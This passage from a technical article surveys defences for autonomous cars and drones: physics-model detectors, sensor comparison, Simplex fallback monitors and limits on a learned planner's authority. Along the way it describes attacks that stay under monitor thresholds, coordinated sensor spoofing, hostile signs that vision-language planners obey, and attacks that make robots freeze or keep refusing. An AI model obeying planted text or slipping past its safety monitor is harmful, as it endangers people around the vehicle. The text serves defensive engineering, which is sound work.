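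These equations are too crude for a real car. They ignore the 0.2 seconds that brake pressure needs to build up, so the detector could mistake the start of ordinary braking for an attack. Choi, Lee and colleagues (*Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, 2018) get a better model by recording normal missions and fitting the coefficients of a standard set of equations to them. All four-rotor drones can use the same equations with different coefficients. The team tested eleven combinations of vehicle and control software on four real and six simulated vehicles.

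The detector raised no false alarms in 20 new missions per combination. It caught every attack in another 20, after 0.2 seconds on average, and slowed the control software by less than 2.3 percent. With only 20 missions, though, the true miss rate for any one combination could be as high as 14 percent. The team injected the attacks in software, and many were crude. In one test, most of the attacks replaced the drone's sideways tilt with random angles whose upper limit was 36 degrees or more. A smaller 2017 study by Guo, Kim and colleagues, *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots*, reported similar results, with error rates below 1 percent and delays within 0.4 seconds in 20 experiments on a small robot.

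Quinonez and colleagues argue that the 2018 detector is much weaker against careful attackers. It uses linear equations, although drones don't behave linearly, and it resets its total after each time window, so an attacker can spread a small error over several windows. Their own detector uses nonlinear equations and CUSUM. In their drone tests, it caught nearly every attack with a false alarm rate below 2 percent, while the older method had a rate of about 40 percent when it caught nearly as many. They also falsified the altitude reading for 20 seconds, staying just under each detector's threshold. The drone with the older detector crashed, while the drone with the new one drifted a little and recovered. On a model car, their detector raised the alarm 0.1 seconds after the lane position was falsified by half a metre.

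This comes from the developers of the rival method, so it may favour their design. But both teams agree that no model predicts a vehicle perfectly and that an attacker can hide within the remaining error. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) reports an attack that moved a vehicle 1.25 metres off its intended line and out of its lane, while no monitor flagged more than 2.4 percent of the samples.

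Unusual but harmless conditions cause false alarms. In a simulation by Quinonez and colleagues, a gust of wind set off a false alarm until they gave the model readings from a wind sensor. For the car, a steep hill, a trailer or a wet road could have the same effect. A carmaker also has to fit a separate model to each type of car. Choi and colleagues found that a model made for one drone predicted that drone's behaviour badly when it ran different control software.

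These detectors need recordings of normal driving but not of attacks. Their alarms are also easier to interpret, because a message such as "requested 19.5 metres per second, measured 20.0" shows which quantity is wrong. Quinonez and colleagues use this argument against neural networks, whose alarms they consider uninformative.

### Rules learned from normal traffic

Outside researchers can't apply equations of motion to a car whose message formats are secret. In *ATHENA*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) try to find regularities without decoding the messages. For each identifier, their software records how much the contents change from one message to the next and sorts the changes into groups. It then looks for groups that always occur together across identifiers and stores each combination as a rule. The software treats a message that breaks the learned pattern as an attack. A remote server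 does the heavy computation needed to find the rules, and the car only checks messages against them.

On the four kinds of masquerade attack in the ROAD recordings, ATHENA's average accuracy was 91.2 percent, and 84 percent of its alarms were correct. It did worst on the reversing lights, with an accuracy of 83 percent. The share of correct alarms would be far lower in everyday driving, where attacks are rare. Some of the figures are inconsistent. For the false wheel speeds, the stated precision and recall imply an F1 of 0.98, but the table gives 0.92, perhaps because the team averaged its scores differently.

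The ATHENA paper describes its rules as physical knowledge of the vehicle. One example is that the brake pedal is at its maximum when the accelerator pedal is coming up. Unlike an equation of motion, this rule describes habits in the recordings, since a driver can also lift off the accelerator and coast. ATHENA therefore avoids the shortage of attack data but still has the problem of biased normal data, and ROAD's normal data comes mostly from a car on rollers.

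### Comparing one sensor with another

A car can also compare two independent measurements of the same thing. If its satellite position moves four metres sideways in a tenth of a second while its wheel and steering sensors show it driving straight, the satellite position is almost certainly wrong. This check needs no example of satellite spoofing, and it works against any attack that changes one measurement without the other.

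A patient attacker can make a false satellite position agree with the vehicle's other sensors. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that systems combining several sensors may remain vulnerable to false signals that fit the vehicle's own motion. If the false position drifts sideways at 0.1 metres per second while the car travels at 20 metres per second, the difference looks like a steering error of about 0.3 degrees. After 20 seconds, the position is two metres off.

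A coordinated attack on both sensors defeats the comparison outright. If the LiDAR and the radar measure the van at distances *d*₁ and *d*₂, the check uses the difference *d*₁ − *d*₂. An attacker who adds the same false distance δ to both leaves it unchanged:

$$(d_1 + \delta) - (d_2 + \delta) = d_1 - d_2$$

The frustum attack exploits a simpler gap, because a camera doesn't measure distance and so its images can't contradict a false one. Tsai and colleagues add that more sensors of the same type help against random faults but not against an attacker who knows how to target that type, and that comparing data with other cars fails when none is in range. Quinonez and colleagues say their own detector needs at least one combination of sensors and actuators that still reveals the attack.

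The comparison can also be between two different models given the same camera image. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, suggest running a vision-language model beside the usual perception software. They attacked sign recognition with shadows, lane keeping with a dirty patch on the road, and vehicle detection with camouflage paint. Conventional networks lost 33 to 74 percentage points of accuracy, with one sign classifier falling from 96 to 23 percent. The vision-language models, which had not been trained on such attacks, lost fewer than 8 points on average.

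The attacks targeted conventional networks, so the result is little evidence of how well the defence would work against an attacker who targets the second model. The CHAI experiments showed that a model that can read can also follow instructions on a hostile sign, so adding one blocks some attacks but makes another possible. The second model is also slow. The team treats 250 to 500 milliseconds per image as normal for vision software, compared with 41 milliseconds in the time budget above. At motorway speed, a vehicle travels 15 metres in half a second.

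When two measurements disagree, the car's software still has to select which one to rely on. Engineers can sometimes avoid this choice by programming the response that is safest whichever one is correct, such as slowing down.

### A simple controller in reserve

The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s for the related problem of using a sophisticated controller that nobody can fully verify. Simplex adds a second controller, simple enough for engineers to prove that it works, and a monitor that switches between them. The complex controller stays in control as long as the simple one could still take over safely, and the monitor switches before that stops being true. Sha's 2001 article on the idea gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller used the older, well-understood control laws of the 747.

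In the example car, the learned planner is the complex controller, and the simple one only brakes in a straight line. The planner may stay in charge while

$$d > \frac{v^2}{2a} + v\,t$$

where *d* is the distance to the nearest obstacle, *v* is the speed, *a* is the braking the car can rely on, and *t* is the time from the check until the brakes take hold. At 30 metres per second, with *a* = 8 and *t* = 0.3 seconds, the limit is 56 + 9 = 65 metres. If the van comes that close and the planner hasn't slowed down, the monitor brakes.

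The monitor responds the same way whether the planner failed because of a backdoor, a hostile sign or an ordinary bug, so nobody has to list these causes or collect examples of them. It also saves the time a detector would spend gathering evidence of an attack, because it only checks a distance.

The monitor still needs a true value for each quantity in the formula. If a laser has erased the van from the only sensor that measures *d*, the monitor will let the planner drive into it. Liu and colleagues warn that even a perfectly built verifier can give an illusion of safety if somebody has forged the state it checks. On a wet road that allows braking at only 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 99 metres, so a monitor set for a dry road would switch far too late.

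The monitor must also be able to act. Quinonez and colleagues point out that if other software in the vehicle may be compromised, the monitor has to read the sensors directly and be the only module allowed to command the motors. For the car, this suggests a separate computer with its own radar and a protected connection to the brakes. An attacker who fools that radar with a ghost object can still make the car stop.

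Simplex works only if a safe fallback exists. A car can usually stop, but a drone can't stop its motors in the air. *Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles* (Choi, Kate and colleagues, 2020) describes how a vehicle can keep going for a while by using predicted readings in place of those from an attacked sensor. The paper reports that this prevented crashes on six vehicle systems, including a real drone and a real rover. The predictions become less accurate over time, so the method gives the vehicle time to land or stop but can't replace the sensor for a whole journey.

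Tsai and colleagues propose a related design, in which a verified backup module takes over when a detector flags the main one. In their version, the backup doesn't start if the detector misses the attack. They also have the car's computer regularly calculate a fingerprint of its software files, such as the model's parameters, to detect tampering. This needs no examples of attacks, but it can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the file when the carmaker took the reference fingerprint.

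### What a sign may change

A learned planner can also do less harm if it has less power. Liu and colleagues argue that the main question about a piece of text is whether its source has the right to change what the robot does. "Turn left" may come from the owner, a poster or another robot. They want every piece of information to be labelled with its source, its age and the actions it may influence.

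For the car, the rule could be that text in the surroundings may slow it down or suggest another route, but may never make it ignore an obstacle its sensors have measured. In a case like the CHAI robot test, a few lines of ordinary code could block the model's command to proceed whenever a distance sensor detects something in the path. The drone that landed on the wrong roof is harder to handle because the code would need some way to measure what makes a roof dangerous.

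Tests on robots suggest that such limits can work. RoboGuard, which Zachary Ravichandran and colleagues presented in 2025, turns general safety rules into precise conditions for the robot's current surroundings, such as never entering a certain area, and replaces plans that break them. In their experiments, it cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92 percent to below 2.5 percent. The language model that writes the conditions never receives the user's prompt, so a malicious prompt can't reach it directly. But the conditions depend on the robot's map of its surroundings, so a false entry in the map would carry over into them.

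Models that go straight from images to movements may produce no plan to check. Liu and colleagues note that a designer can then enforce limits only on the model's actions. Alpamayo's actions are accelerations and curvatures. A car's sideways acceleration is the square of its speed times the curvature, so at 30 metres per second, a limit of 3 metres per second squared rules out any curve with a radius under 300 metres. This check takes almost no time, but a car driving straight into the van at constant speed would pass it, because its curvature and acceleration are both zero. The car therefore also needs a check on its distance from obstacles, which requires trusting its sensors.

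Liu and colleagues also describe SilentDrift, an attack in which slight changes to a robot's movements add up over time, so a check on each action may find nothing wrong. In a car, a limit on total deviation from the lane would catch this drift if the car could still locate the lane correctly.

Some designers use a second language model as the judge, which can handle situations that no rule covers. However, it is slow and may share the planner's weaknesses if both come from the same model. Written rules are quick but never complete, and strict ones block reasonable actions, such as a car crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down van.

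Attackers can also exploit a robot's ability to stop safely. The survey by Liu and colleagues includes FreezeVLA, which uses altered images to make a robot freeze, and an attack that triggers a robot's safety rules so that the robot keeps refusing or stopping. A robot that never moves would get a perfect score if tests measured only safety. Liu and colleagues recommend that tests of a safety monitor also report how often it intervenes, how much it slows the robot, and whether the robot still completes its normal tasks.

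### The defences against the four constraints

Engineers can combine these defences, since each leaves different constraints in place.

| Defence | Unknown ways in | Scarce or biased data | Little time | Human understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message authentication | Relieves it for forged bus messages; leaves false readings and compromised senders | Relieves it; needs no recordings | Adds under a millisecond per message, but uses bus capacity | Relieves it; a wrong code has few innocent causes |
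| Physical model | Relieves it for attacks that break the predicted motion; leaves slow, careful ones | Relieves the need for attacks; still needs normal driving from the same vehicle | Leaves it; evidence takes tenths of a second or more | Partly relieves it; identifies the wrong quantity but not the cause |
| Sensor comparison | Relieves it for attacks on one sensor; leaves coordinated ones | Mostly relieves it | Leaves it; a large second model worsens it | Leaves it; a disagreement doesn't show which sensor is wrong |
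| Simplex monitor | Relieves it for the planner; leaves it for the sensors the monitor trusts | Relieves it | Relieves it; no evidence of an attack needed | Mostly relieves it; nobody has to interpret an alarm before the car reacts |
| Limits on authority | Relieves it for hostile text; leaves harmful actions that the rules allow | Relieves it | Relieves it with coded rules; worsens it with a language model as judge | Relieves it; people can read the broken rule |
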